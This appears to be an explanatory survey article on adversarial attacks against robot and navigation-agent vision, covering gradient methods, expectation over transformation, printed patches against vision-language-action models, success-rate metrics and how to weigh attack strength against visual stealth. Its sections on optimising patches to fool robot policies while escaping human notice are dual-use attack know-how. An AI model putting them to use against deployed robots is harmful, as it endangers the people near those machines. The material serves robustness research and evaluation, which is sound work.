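# Attack Strength and Visual Stealth in Adversarial Attacks on Embodied Perception

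## Adversarial perturbations and machines that act on what they see

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image or object, computed to make a computer vision model err. It can be a faint speckle over a whole photograph or a bright printed square stuck to a wall. Researchers first studied these changes on image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a label. Robots, self-driving vehicles and navigation agents depend on embodied perception, which is vision that informs the decisions of a machine acting in the world, so a wrong label can lead to a wrong movement. An attacker who wants such a failure usually also wants nobody nearby to notice the cause. These two aims tend to conflict, mostly because of how a pattern changes between the object that carries it and the pixels that reach the model.

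### One frame through the loop

In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024) attacked a simulated agent that had to find an object, such as a television, in an unfamiliar home. The agent's camera records an image, and a perception model searches it for the television. The model is a neural network called Mask R-CNN, which outlines and names the objects it detects. The rest of the software uses the result to choose a movement. After the agent moves, the camera records a new view and the cycle repeats. Chen and colleagues attached a computed pattern to the target object so that Mask R-CNN would fail to report it.

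*Safety of Embodied Navigation*, a survey by Wang, Hu and Mu (2025), formalizes this cycle. At time step t, the agent receives a set of views V_t and picks a command c_t based on those views, its instruction, and its earlier observations and commands. The run ends when it picks "stop". An attack replaces V_t with V_t + δ_t, where δ_t is the perturbation, and succeeds at that step if the agent picks a different command. Because the next views depend on that command, an error carries forward even if the perturbation is no longer in view.

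This feedback separates embodied systems from a classifier on a server. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, point out that physical dynamics can amplify a failure before anything corrects it. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, note that reasoning, planning and action all depend on perception, so a misclassified object can lead to a dangerous action. But the loop also gives the machine more chances, because a later view can correct an error made in an earlier one. With the pattern in place, Mask R-CNN missed the television in Chen and colleagues' study in about 98% of test views, compared with 19% without the pattern. The agent still reached the television in 60% of its runs, down from 100%.

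### How a gradient finds the change

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a "hardly perceptible" change to an image could make a network misclassify it, and that they could find the change by maximising the network's prediction error. A network calculates its output from the image's pixel values, and a loss is a number that measures how wrong that output is. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image lists, for every pixel value, how fast the loss would change if that value increased slightly. Engineers normally use gradients in training, to adjust the model so that the loss falls. An attacker instead uses them to adjust the image so that the loss rises, leaving the model unchanged.

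The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label and J the loss. The norm bound ε is the most that any pixel value may change. Each value moves by ε, up where that raises the loss and down where it doesn't. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer computes the loss for that answer and changes the pixels to lower it. Later methods take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each, and clip the result so that the total change to each pixel value stays within ε.

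Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of n pixel values, to argue that many tiny changes can add up to a large effect. If the weights have average magnitude m and every pixel value moves by ε in the harmful direction, the output shifts by εmn. For a fixed ε, this shift grows with n, and even a 224 by 224 colour image has about 150,000 values. Random noise of the same size does little because its helpful and harmful changes roughly cancel. Goodfellow's team fooled the image classifier GoogLeNet by changing pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

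The effect of such an attack is the sum of many tiny shifts, so the attack might fail unless most of them reach the model with the right sign.

### What the camera destroys

A digital attack alters the pixels themselves, either after the camera has recorded them or in a stored file. A physical attack alters an object or its surroundings, which the camera then records. Digital attacks are easier to compute and repeat, but using one against a robot requires control of the video feed, which Chen and colleagues note attackers typically lack. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe the physical route as a "virtual-real-virtual" process, in which an attacker computes a pattern and produces it physically, and a camera converts the result back into pixels. Each conversion loses part of the pattern, because printers reproduce colours inaccurately and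 sensors add noise. Distance, angle, blur and lighting then change what reaches the model from one frame to the next.

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed perturbed images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and gave the cropped photographs to the classifier. They used 102 randomly chosen images for each setting. To measure how often the attack lost its effect, they took the images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the perturbation and wrongly after it, and counted how many it labelled correctly again in the photographs. The table gives this share for the one-step method above and for a many-step method that targets the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

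| Largest change per pixel value (out of 255) | One-step attacks undone | Many-step attacks undone |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% | 72.2% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 90.3% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 82.1% |

For the one-step method, the fainter the perturbation, the more often photographing the image destroyed its effect. The many-step attack fared worse at every bound. At a bound of 16, it was far stronger on the original files, where the classifier got only 1% of the images right, against 36% under the one-step attack. On the photographs, however, the classifier recovered to 60% on the many-step images and stayed at 36% on the one-step images. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the finer pattern of the many-step perturbations, which depend on exact combinations of pixel values. In separate tests with simulated distortions, changes in brightness and contrast weakened the attacks only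 a little, while blur, noise and JPEG compression weakened them much more.

Distance also affects whether an attack works. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, printed perturbed stop signs and photographed them from two distances. From half a metre, an iterative attack cut the detection rate from 65% to 29%. From a metre and a half, the detector found 28% of the clean signs and 27% of the perturbed ones, so the attack had stopped working, though the detector was also missing most of the clean signs. They concluded that a car approaching a sign would read most frames correctly. But when they tested a different model, a traffic-sign classifier, a one-step attack produced coarser patterns that did more damage from the longer distance. That test used only 30 signs, but its result is consistent with fine detail being lost first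 as distance increases.

### Averaging over conditions

Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could build a perturbation that works under many or most viewing conditions. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that one could. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), replaces the single image in the attack with an average over simulated conditions:

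maximise E_{t∼T} [ log P(y_target | t(x′)) ], while keeping E_{t∼T} [ d(t(x′), t(x)) ] small

T is a collection of distortions, such as rotations, changes of scale, lighting shifts and camera noise, and t is one distortion drawn from it. P is the probability the model gives to the attacker's chosen label, and d measures the visible difference between the altered and original versions. At every step, the computer draws a fresh batch of distortions, applies them to the current pattern, and averages the resulting gradients. Pixel changes that help under one distortion but hurt under another cancel out in the average, while those that work across the batch accumulate. For a solid object, t also includes rendering the object from a random viewpoint.

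With EOT, 1,000 altered images produced the chosen wrong label under 96.4% of random distortions on average. Athalye and colleagues also 3D-printed a turtle, which the classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in 2. The attack worked less well on a printed baseball, which the classifier labelled an espresso in 59 photographs and a baseball in 10.

A pattern that has to keep working as the viewpoint changes must be stronger, and usually coarser, and both make it easier to see. Athalye and colleagues write that "generally, the larger the distribution, the larger the perturbation required". Their solid objects needed an average colour change about a hundred times that of their flat images. The two tests also differ in other ways, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but the increase is consistent with the findings above. According to *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples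 in the Physical World* (Xu, Szyller and colleagues, 2024), many designers of physical attacks have dropped the limit on pixel changes, which leaves "obvious or even strange visual patterns".

Xu and colleagues also have the best evidence that the tension between attack strength and stealth isn't inevitable. They computed the loss on photographs of real printouts, so they didn't have to guess at the distortions. For the gradient alone, they assumed that the printer and camera left the image unchanged. With a bound of 4 out of 255, the classifier recognised none of their six printed images, compared with three for a standard attack under the same bound. In a driving simulator, a patch bounded at 8 out of 255 lowered a detector's average precision, a score that combines missed and false detections, from 43.29% to 4.22%. An unbounded patch lowered it to zero, so keeping the patch faint weakened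 the attack by about four percentage points. The printed-image test was an easy one, however, because the six images were flat and photographed from roughly the same position. Physical attacks seem to need much of their extra visibility because the attacker doesn't know the viewing conditions, which are especially hard to predict when a robot moves through a house.

### Patches, textures and access to the model

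One response is to stop hiding the perturbation. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown et al., 2017) explores what becomes possible once an attacker "no longer restricts themselves to imperceptible changes". An adversarial patch is a perturbation, often printable, that is confined to one region. The pixels in that region can take any value, so the pattern can be bold enough to still work when captured by a camera. In the paper's best-known example, a sticker placed on a table led a classifier to label the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

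The main alternative to a flat patch is to recolour an object's whole surface. Such a texture follows the object's shape and is visible from every side, whereas a flat patch foreshortens or disappears as the viewer moves. Chen and colleagues chose a patch for their television partly because they considered retexturing or replacing household objects costly. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, add that a texture computed for one object's geometry is tied to that object. They placed a single patch beneath the item a robot arm was to handle, and found that they could reuse the patch with other items without recomputing it. Their method still uses EOT, combined with a geometric model of how the patch looks from two cameras at once.

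How an attacker finds the pattern depends on what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly, as Chen and colleagues did. In the black-box setting, the attacker has no access to the parameters. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines a strict version of this setting for vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The attacker can submit images and instructions but sees only the predicted actions. The attacker can then estimate a gradient by trying many random variations and noting which ones bring the actions closer to the target. The other black-box method, transfer, is to compute a perturbation on an accessible stand-in model and hope that it also fools the model under attack. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that a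 perturbation computed on one network can fool another.

An adversarial patch computed on one robot policy often works on another, up to a point. Liu and colleagues computed a patch on a policy called FastWAM, where it lowered the share of completed tasks from 95.5% to 35.25%. On a second policy, LaWAM, which was not used to compute the patch, it lowered the share from 99% to 41.75%. A random patch, used as a control, lowered FastWAM's share to 62.25% but LaWAM's only to 92.25%. More than half of the damage on FastWAM may therefore come from simply having an unfamiliar square on the table.

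### Too faint to see, or too ordinary to notice

Stealthiness here means how unlikely a human observer is to notice an attack or find it suspicious. An attack can be stealthy because it is imperceptible, meaning too faint to see, or because it is natural, meaning visible but ordinary-looking. A small ε is a suitable measure of imperceptibility, but not of naturalness. A framed photograph on a wall changes thousands of pixels by large amounts, so it would count as a huge perturbation under ε, even though it looks ordinary to visitors.

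The survey of physical attacks by Wang and colleagues makes a similar distinction: digital attacks are meant to be almost invisible, while physical ones need only be "perceptible but not conspicuous". The physical standard is much harder to formalize because it depends on the room and what people expect to find there. It has also been studied less. Han and colleagues observe that researchers working on visual attacks against VLA models have paid limited attention to naturalness compared with success and transfer. They make their own patches with an image-generating model, which keeps the patches close to pictures a person might have lying around.

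The patch on the television is somewhere between the two kinds. Chen and colleagues made its opacity adjustable as well as its colours, so that the object can show through, and they present the result as natural-looking. They optimised the colours first and then the opacity, both times to make Mask R-CNN miss the object. The opacity stage raised the share of missed views from 89% to 98%. Their loss does not measure whether a person in the room would notice the patch.

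## Why attacks are often scored on success alone

Chen and colleagues leave out the human observer, as other researchers often do. Researchers usually score an attack with one number, the attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which it has its intended effect. Studies differ in what they count as a trial and as an effect, so two attacks with the same ASR may have done very different amounts of damage. None of the common versions of ASR depends on how the attack looks to a person.

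### What counts as a success

For an image classifier, a trial is one image, and the score is the share of altered images that the classifier gets wrong. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, write it as:

E_{(x,y)} [ 1( f(x + δ) ≠ y ) ]

x is a test image, y its correct label, δ the perturbation computed for it, and f the classifier. The term 1(…) equals one if the classifier is wrong and zero if it is right, so the average is an error rate. If the attacker wants one particular wrong label, only that label counts as a success. Images that the classifier gets wrong even without the perturbation also count as successes, unless the researchers exclude them. The score also depends on how well the researchers searched for δ. Gilmer and colleagues cite later work showing that 18 proposed defences were less robust than their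 inventors had reported.

For an object detector, a trial is often one view of the object, and the attack succeeds if the detector misses it. Chen and colleagues score attacks this way, by the share of views missed. This score doesn't depend on the order of the views, so it can't show whether the robot recovered from a miss.

The task success rate is the share of complete runs in which the machine finishes its task. Some papers report the failure rate instead. Both rates include the effects of feedback between action and perception, but neither distinguishes between kinds of failure. An arm that stops short of a cup and an arm that sweeps the cup off the table both count as one failed run. Robots also fail without being attacked. OpenVLA, an open-source VLA model, fails between 45% and 48% of the longest tasks in a standard simulator in unaltered scenes, so a failure rate of 50% on those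 tasks would be weak evidence of an attack.

An attacker may instead want the robot to take a particular action, such as freezing. Researchers can then count the steps at which the robot's action matches the target, although in Han and colleagues' tests the unattacked policy already matched it 25% of the time. A matching step is also some way from a matching outcome. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) recommend scoring the robot's plan and the final state of the world separately:

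P-ASR = (1/N) Σ 1( plan i meets the attacker's goal )

E-ASR = (1/N) Σ 1( final state i meets the attacker's goal )

Suppose N, the number of test tasks, is 100. The robot adopts the attacker's goal in 80 of its plans, but the room ends up as the attacker wanted only 30 times. P-ASR is 80% and E-ASR is 30%. A study that reported only P-ASR would hide how often the attack changed the plan without producing the intended physical result.

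### A 2023 count of stealth claims

In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 48 papers on physical attacks and found 20 that emphasised how natural or stealthy their attacks were. Eleven of those 20 contained no experiment to support the claim. Five included tests with human participants, but the procedures differed widely, and many of these studies neglected the gap between the attacks and natural images.

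In 11 of the 20, the authors relied on the attack's close resemblance to some natural image. Li and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because it is unclear whether just any natural image will do. One attack they examined constrains the pattern on a car to resemble a picture of a bird, which is a natural image but would look odd on a car door. The groups overlap, so their sizes add up to more than 20.

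The count is from 2023, and the team had a reason to stress the gap, since the same paper introduces PAN, a dataset of human naturalness ratings for simulated attacks on cars. Still, by this count, only nine of the 20 papers that claimed stealth supported the claim with any experiment. The other 28 papers did not emphasise stealth, so the lack of a test is less of a fault in them.

### Three recent attacks on robot policies

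The count predates the first systematic study of patch attacks on VLA models, which appeared in 2024. Three later attacks are examples of current practice. All three teams tested on LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of ten robot-arm tasks, and used patches covering about 5% of the camera image.

| Attack | Main measure | Runs per task group | Points of comparison | Measure of appearance in the main results |
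|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPA-RFAS (2025) | Task success rate | 100 | No patch, earlier patches | None, but a limit on area |
| EDPA (2025) | Task failure rate | 500, repeated three times | No patch, random noise, earlier patches | None |
| VLA-Hijack (2026) | Task failure rate | 500 | No patch, random noise, a picture of a robot arm, earlier patches | None |

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) present UPA-RFAS in *When Robots Obey the Patch*. They compute a patch on one VLA model and use it against others. In their strongest transfer result, the patch cut another model's average task success from 98.25% to 5.75%. In a few trials on a real robot, covering three tasks, the robot failed every time the patch was present.

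The "invisible" perturbation in their paper is a training aid. While computing the patch, they add faint noise to the training images to counteract the patch, so that it has to work on harder images. The finished patch's own pixel values are not restricted to faint changes.

The nearest thing to a stealth result is a test of patch size. Against a model that completed 97% of its tasks with no patch, Lu and colleagues found the following:

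| Share of the image covered | Average task success |
|---|---|
| 3% | 79.75% |
| 5% | 61.50% |
| 7% | 39.00% |
| 10% | 20.75% |

They call the 5% patch "relatively compact and unobtrusive" and a good compromise between visual footprint and strength. They measured strength over 400 runs per patch size, but judged visual footprint by area alone, without testing whether anyone would notice the square. Strength also rises less steadily with patch size than the averages suggest. On the spatial tasks, the 10% patch did less damage than the 7% patch, with task success at 41% rather than 28%.

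In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025), the EDPA patch raised OpenVLA's failure rate to 100% in all four task groups. The average failure rate was about 25% with no patch and 47% with a patch of random noise. Random noise therefore accounted for roughly 21 of the 75 percentage points of increase, and without that control a reader would credit all 75 to the computed pattern.

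Two earlier attacks scored between 92% and 99.6% in the same test. All three attacks score so close to 100% that success rates hardly distinguish them, and appearance is one of the few remaining things that could. Xu and colleagues print the patches side by side and observe that they all look somewhat like robot arms. They use the likeness as a clue to what the model has learned, but don't discuss how a bystander would interpret it.

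Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) created the likeness deliberately in *VLA-Hijack*. They argue that a VLA model must locate its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement. They therefore optimised the patch to weaken the model's internal response to the real arm and to make its response to the patch more like its response to an arm. The patch caused failure in every run on the model used to compute it, and in an average of 61.64% of runs on 11 other models. With a plain picture of a robot arm, the failure rate averaged 19.56% on those 11 models, but rose from 16% to 66.2% on the model used to compute the patch.

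Every term in the objective concerns the model's internal features, and none measures how the patch looks to a human observer. This makes the method different from visual camouflage, which means shaping a visible perturbation to resemble something expected in the scene, even though the patches show recognisable joints and grippers. A square of robot parts on a workbench might pass as a manual page or might look very strange, and Fu and colleagues report no test of how people perceive it.

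These three papers don't represent all recent work on VLA models. *TRAP* (2026) includes stealth terms in its patch attack's objective, on the grounds that patches optimised without them tend to be conspicuous. Han and colleagues evaluated naturalness as well as success.

### How appearance dropped out of the score

Attacks are often scored on success alone partly because success is easier to measure than visual stealth. The simulator can check automatically whether the robot finished its task. One set of results for VLA-Hijack covers 72,000 runs (12 models under 12 conditions, with 500 runs each), and no person had to watch any of them. Human judgement is slower. For PAN, Li and colleagues had 126 people rate images for up to 35 minutes each. They paid each person $15, or under $2,000 in total, so the main obstacle is probably the work of running such a study rather than the money.

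The habit also comes from earlier research on defences. Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences had used nearly the same rules, which let the attacker change a test image by no more than a norm bound ε. Under those rules, a success rate looks like a complete result, because if nobody will notice a change within ε, all the attacks are equally stealthy and can be compared on strength alone.

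The guarantee is weak because, beyond very small values, ε is a poor guide even to whether people can see a change. Shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is hard to spot, yet it changes many pixel values by large amounts. Two altered images can also be the same distance from the original and look very different, one almost untouched and the other plainly damaged. No limit on pixel values can account for how long someone looks or whether they have a reason to search for differences, though both affect whether they notice a change, as Gilmer and colleagues also point out.

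Physical attacks then removed the bound and kept the score. In their survey of physical attacks, Wang and colleagues point out that patches don't fully meet the original definition of an adversarial example, which required an imperceptibly small change. They offer a revised definition with a condition on naturalness:

‖x_adv‖_ℵ < ε

The symbol ℵ in the condition stands for a measure of how suspicious the result looks to people, but the definition doesn't specify the measure. Without one, comparing two patches by success rate no longer controls for stealth, even by assumption.

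Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure visual stealth. Li and colleagues call existing evaluations of naturalness "case-by-case", and researchers disagree even about which kinds of attack are easier to notice. Fu and colleagues contrast visible patches with imperceptible noise spread over the image. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about pictures, argues that noise over the whole image leaves more noticeable traces than a few altered patches. That argument assumes that both attacks have the same perturbation budget. The robot patches above have no limit on their pixel values, so the two views may be compatible, but neither is a substitute for testing with observers.

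### Whether stealth belongs in the threat model

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and is able to do. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five limits on the inputs an attacker may use:

- **Indistinguishable perturbation:** the attacker starts from a given input and may make only changes that a person cannot detect.
- **Content-preserving perturbation:** the changes may be obvious, but the content must survive, as when someone crops a pirated film to evade a filter.
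- **Non-suspicious input:** the attacker may use anything that looks real to a person.
- **Content-constrained input:** the attacker may use anything that carries the required content, such as the advertisement in a spam email.
- **Unconstrained input:** the attacker may use anything at all.

A patch in a robot's workspace could fall under the non-suspicious or the unconstrained case, depending on who is there. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of banned visitors trying to get past face-recognition cameras. Their disguises have to look like ordinary faces if guards patrol the entrance, but if nobody is watching, they can wear whatever fools the cameras. By the same reasoning, a patch in an unstaffed warehouse at night can look like anything.

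Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where an attack would have to be indistinguishable from the original input, and found no compelling example. They accept that subtlety can help an attacker deny responsibility or use the attack for longer before anyone discovers it. But an attacker who can't make a subtle change can often succeed with an obvious one.

There is also a logical argument for testing without a stealth requirement. Let P be all patches of a given size, S the smaller set of patches that would look ordinary, and A(δ) the success rate of patch δ. Then:

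max_{δ∈S} A(δ) ≤ max_{δ∈P} A(δ)

Ordinary-looking patches are a subset of all patches, so the strongest of them can't be stronger than the strongest patch overall. A robot that withstands every patch will also withstand every ordinary-looking one. In a worst-case robustness test, requiring stealth could only weaken the attacker and make the robot look safer than it is.

The inequality applies to the strongest possible patch, though, and researchers can only test the strongest one they have found. Xu and colleagues' defence shows how much the two can differ. They retrained OpenVLA's visual encoder on EDPA patches, after which EDPA caused failure in 39.4% of runs on the spatial tasks. UADA, an earlier attack that also places no restriction on appearance, still caused failure in 65.4%. Testing the retrained model with EDPA alone would therefore have underestimated the worst case by at least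 26 percentage points. A camouflaged patch could expose a similar gap, particularly if a defence has learned to recognise the textures of unrestricted patches. Stealthy attacks are therefore of some use even in a worst-case test, as additional attempts to find the highest failure rate.

Li and colleagues take the opposing position, writing that people can "easily detect and remove unnatural attacks". If so, a success rate measured with the patch in place overestimates the danger. In an invented example, a conspicuous patch makes a robot fail 95% of the time, but someone removes it after the first 10 of the day's 100 runs. An ordinary-looking patch makes the robot fail 40% of the time and stays up for all 100. The first causes about 10 failures and the second about 40, so ranking them by success rate would put the less harmful patch first.

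How much this matters depends on whether people remove conspicuous patches, and there is little evidence that they do. Li and colleagues asked participants to rate how natural an image looked after viewing it for 2.5 seconds. Those ratings are weak evidence of what someone would do after walking past an odd sticker at work, unaware that it affects the robot. That person might notice the sticker without finding it suspicious, or might suspect something and still leave it alone.

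An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed, however, has simpler options than a computed pattern. Gilmer and colleagues observe that anyone hoping to make self-driving cars miss a stop sign could put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. An attacker could similarly cover a robot's camera. An unrestricted patch is therefore useful for finding out how a model fails, but it may not predict what attackers will do, because they could choose simpler sabotage instead.

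The two positions suit different evaluation questions. Success rates alone are enough for an engineer who wants to know how badly a model can fail when a hostile pattern is in view, provided the study tries several attacks and includes runs with no patch and with a random one. An operator who wants to know how often a robot will fail in a ward full of nurses also needs to know how long such a pattern would stay in place, so the study must also measure how the pattern would look to the people there. Lu and colleagues describe their result as "a practical patch-based threat", but on the evidence of task success alone, that description fits robots that work unobserved much better than robots that work among people.

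## Putting attack strength and stealth in one objective

An attacker who wants a patch to fool a robot without being noticed by people nearby has to decide how much attack strength to trade for stealth. Researchers express this trade-off with two losses. The attack loss measures how far the model is from the failure the attacker wants, and the stealth loss penalises a conspicuous appearance. There are two standard ways to combine them.

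### A penalty or a limit

The penalty form adds the losses together:

minimise L_attack(δ) + λ · L_stealth(δ)

The constraint form keeps them apart:

minimise L_attack(δ), subject to L_stealth(δ) ≤ τ

Here δ is the perturbation, λ is the stealth weight chosen by the researcher, and τ is the highest stealth loss allowed. With a penalty, the optimization can still select a very conspicuous pattern if the attack is strong enough. A limit excludes any pattern whose stealth loss exceeds τ, but treats all patterns within it as equally stealthy. The norm bound ε is a limit of this type, as is the user-chosen threshold in *CNCA* (2024), a method for generating adversarial textures for vehicles. In its experiments, loosening the threshold made the attack stronger, and survey participants ranked the textures as less natural.

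*The Attack Generator* (Assion, Schlicht et al., 2019), a paper on attacks against the vision of self-driving cars, treats the penalty and constraint forms as nearly interchangeable, because a suitable weight leads to "similar, or sometimes even the same, solutions". The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) also presents a penalty as a way to satisfy a constraint approximately. According to *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), for the two forms to match exactly, both losses must be convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and the penalty weight λ must equal the constraint's Lagrange multiplier.

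The Lagrange multiplier is the rate at which the lowest achievable attack loss falls as τ loosens. λ is therefore the reduction in attack loss needed to justify one more unit of stealth loss. Losses computed through a neural network are rarely convex, though, so the two forms may give different attacks.

### Moving along the front and moving the front

Suppose, as an invented example, that a single number s describes how bold a patch is. The patch succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−s), so each increase in boldness helps less than the one before. Its visibility is s², so each increase costs more. The attacker maximises

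1 − e^(−s) − λs²

The best s is where a small increase in boldness adds as much to the penalty as to success, which happens when e^(−s) = 2λs. For λ = 0.1, that gives s ≈ 1.33, a success rate of 0.73 and a visibility of 1.76. An attacker who instead maximized success with visibility capped at 1.76 would choose the same patch. Raising that cap by 0.1 would raise success by about 0.01, which is λ times the extra visibility.

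Suppose the attacker finds a camouflaged design that cuts visibility to s²/4 at the same boldness. The table shows the best patch of each design at three values of λ.

| λ | Success, plain | Visibility, plain | Success, camouflaged | Visibility, camouflaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.91 | 5.6 | 0.97 | 2.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 1.8 | 0.89 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.36 |

Baia, Di Bari and Poggioni (2021), in *Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach*, give the standard vocabulary for such choices. One attack dominates another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. The attacks that no other attack dominates form the Pareto front. If only the plain design is available, every value of s is on the front, because a bolder patch always succeeds more often and is easier to see. Changing λ moves the attacker along the front.

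Camouflage shifts the trade-off front. At a visibility of 1.76, the attacker can use s = 2.65 instead of 1.33, which raises success from 0.73 to 0.93. No value of λ can produce that combination of visibility and success with the plain design.

Readers of published results can easily confuse the two kinds of change. If one attack succeeds 73% of the time and a newer one 91%, the newer method may be better, or it may only have used a lower λ. Comparing the two at the same λ doesn't settle the question. At λ = 0.5, camouflage raises the chosen patch's visibility from 0.32 to 0.36, because boldness now adds less visibility and the best patch is much bolder. Judged on visibility alone, the camouflage would seem to have backfired. A matched comparison avoids this by holding either attack strength or visibility fixed. At a success rate of 0.73, camouflage cuts visibility from 1.76 to 0.44.

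### Why λ = 0.1 means nothing by itself

In the invented example, success runs from 0 to 1 and both designs use the same measure of visibility, but real losses have no common scale. Ramirez and colleagues write that a coefficient "has no meaning on its own", since it only weights one quantity relative to others that may have different units.

The λ needed for a given attack depends even on the units of the stealth loss. If the loss is the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, storing those values on a scale of 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies it by 255², or 65,025, and λ has to shrink by the same factor to give the same attack. Replacing the sum with an average over a 224 by 224 colour image divides the loss by 150,528. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies its weight by the number of values in the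 image so that one setting can serve for several image sizes. No such conversion exists between a loss that measures colour and one that measures smoothness. A λ of 0.1 in one paper may therefore be a heavier penalty than a λ of 10 in another.

Some researchers weight the attack term instead of the stealth term. AdvCam (2020), a method for camouflaging adversarial patterns, multiplies its attack loss by a weight β. Dividing the whole objective by β doesn't change which attack is best, and it gives a stealth weight of λ = 1/β. Other objectives split a total weight of one, with a share ω for stealth and 1 − ω for attack. That corresponds to λ = ω/(1 − ω), so an ω of 0.5 means a λ of 1, and an ω of 0.9 means a λ of 9. Readers therefore have to check the formula to know whether "we increased the weight" describes a stealthier attack or a stronger one.

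### The Carlini-Wagner constant

The best-known attack weight comes from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They wanted the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier give a chosen label. Whether the classifier gives that label is a yes-or-no matter, which is hard to optimise directly. They replaced it with a function f that is zero or below exactly when the attack works, and minimised

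D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ)

D is the distance between the original image and the altered one. The most effective f they found uses the model's raw score for each label. It subtracts the target label's score from the highest score among the other labels and counts any negative result as zero. Once the target label leads, f is zero and further optimisation only reduces the distance.

Here c multiplies the attack loss. The 2013 attack by Szegedy and colleagues, on which this one builds, multiplied the distance by the constant instead, so raising the constant had the opposite effect. Carlini and Wagner tried values of c from 0.01 to 100 on images of handwritten digits. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1, and when c was above 1 it always succeeded but changed the image more than necessary. A large c makes the early steps greedy, meaning that they lower f as fast as possible regardless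 of the distance.

They concluded that the best c is usually the smallest one that works. In 70% of cases, that c gave a distance within 5% of the best they could find, and in 98% of cases, within 30%. They looked for it by binary search, lowering c after each successful attack and raising it after each failure. With 20 rounds of 10,000 gradient steps, a single image could take 200,000 steps.

This method requires the attack to succeed, and c is only a means of achieving that with the least distortion. The search therefore solves a constrained problem in which attack success is the constraint. Despite its place in the formula, c does not represent how much the attacker cares about strength.

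The best value of c also varies from image to image. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2019) ran the same attack on handwritten digits and found that the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of more than 65,000. Models trained to resist attacks often needed higher values. A single constant would have made the attack too weak on some images and needlessly strong on others. This suggests a problem for patches on robots, which have to work from many viewpoints at once and can't have a separate constant for each.

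Rony and colleagues dropped the constant. Their attack gives each image its own limit on the size of the change, lowering the limit by 5% whenever the attack is succeeding and raising it by 5% whenever the attack is failing. The resulting changes were about as small as Carlini and Wagner's. A run on 1,000 photographs took less than 10 minutes, compared with more than 35 hours for the older method.

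### Compromises that no weight selects

A weighted sum has a further weakness, which no amount of tuning can fix. Suppose an attacker has only three options:

| Option | Visibility | Success | Success − λ × visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pale patch | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 − λ |
| Bold patch | 2 | 1.0 | 1 − 2λ |

The bold patch, the pale patch and no patch are all on the Pareto front, since more success always comes with more visibility. But the pale patch beats no patch only if λ is below 0.3, and it beats the bold patch only if λ is above 0.7, so it is never the best choice. As λ rises past 0.5, the best choice changes from the bold patch to no patch. With a visibility limit of 1 instead, the best choice is the pale patch.

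The pale patch is worth using if guards take down anything with a visibility above 1, because the bold patch then never survives and the pale one is the only patch that works. If only average visibility matters, an attacker does better by tossing a coin each morning between the bold patch and no patch. The average visibility is still 1, but the attack succeeds half the time instead of 30% of the time.

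*Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) explains that a weighted sum can reach every point of a convex front but may miss parts of a non-convex one. The plain and camouflaged fronts in the earlier example both bend outwards, so varying λ reaches every point on them. The pale patch, however, sits in a dent, below the straight line between its neighbours. Dents could well be common in attacks on detectors, because lowering the detector's confidence achieves nothing until it falls below the threshold for reporting an object.

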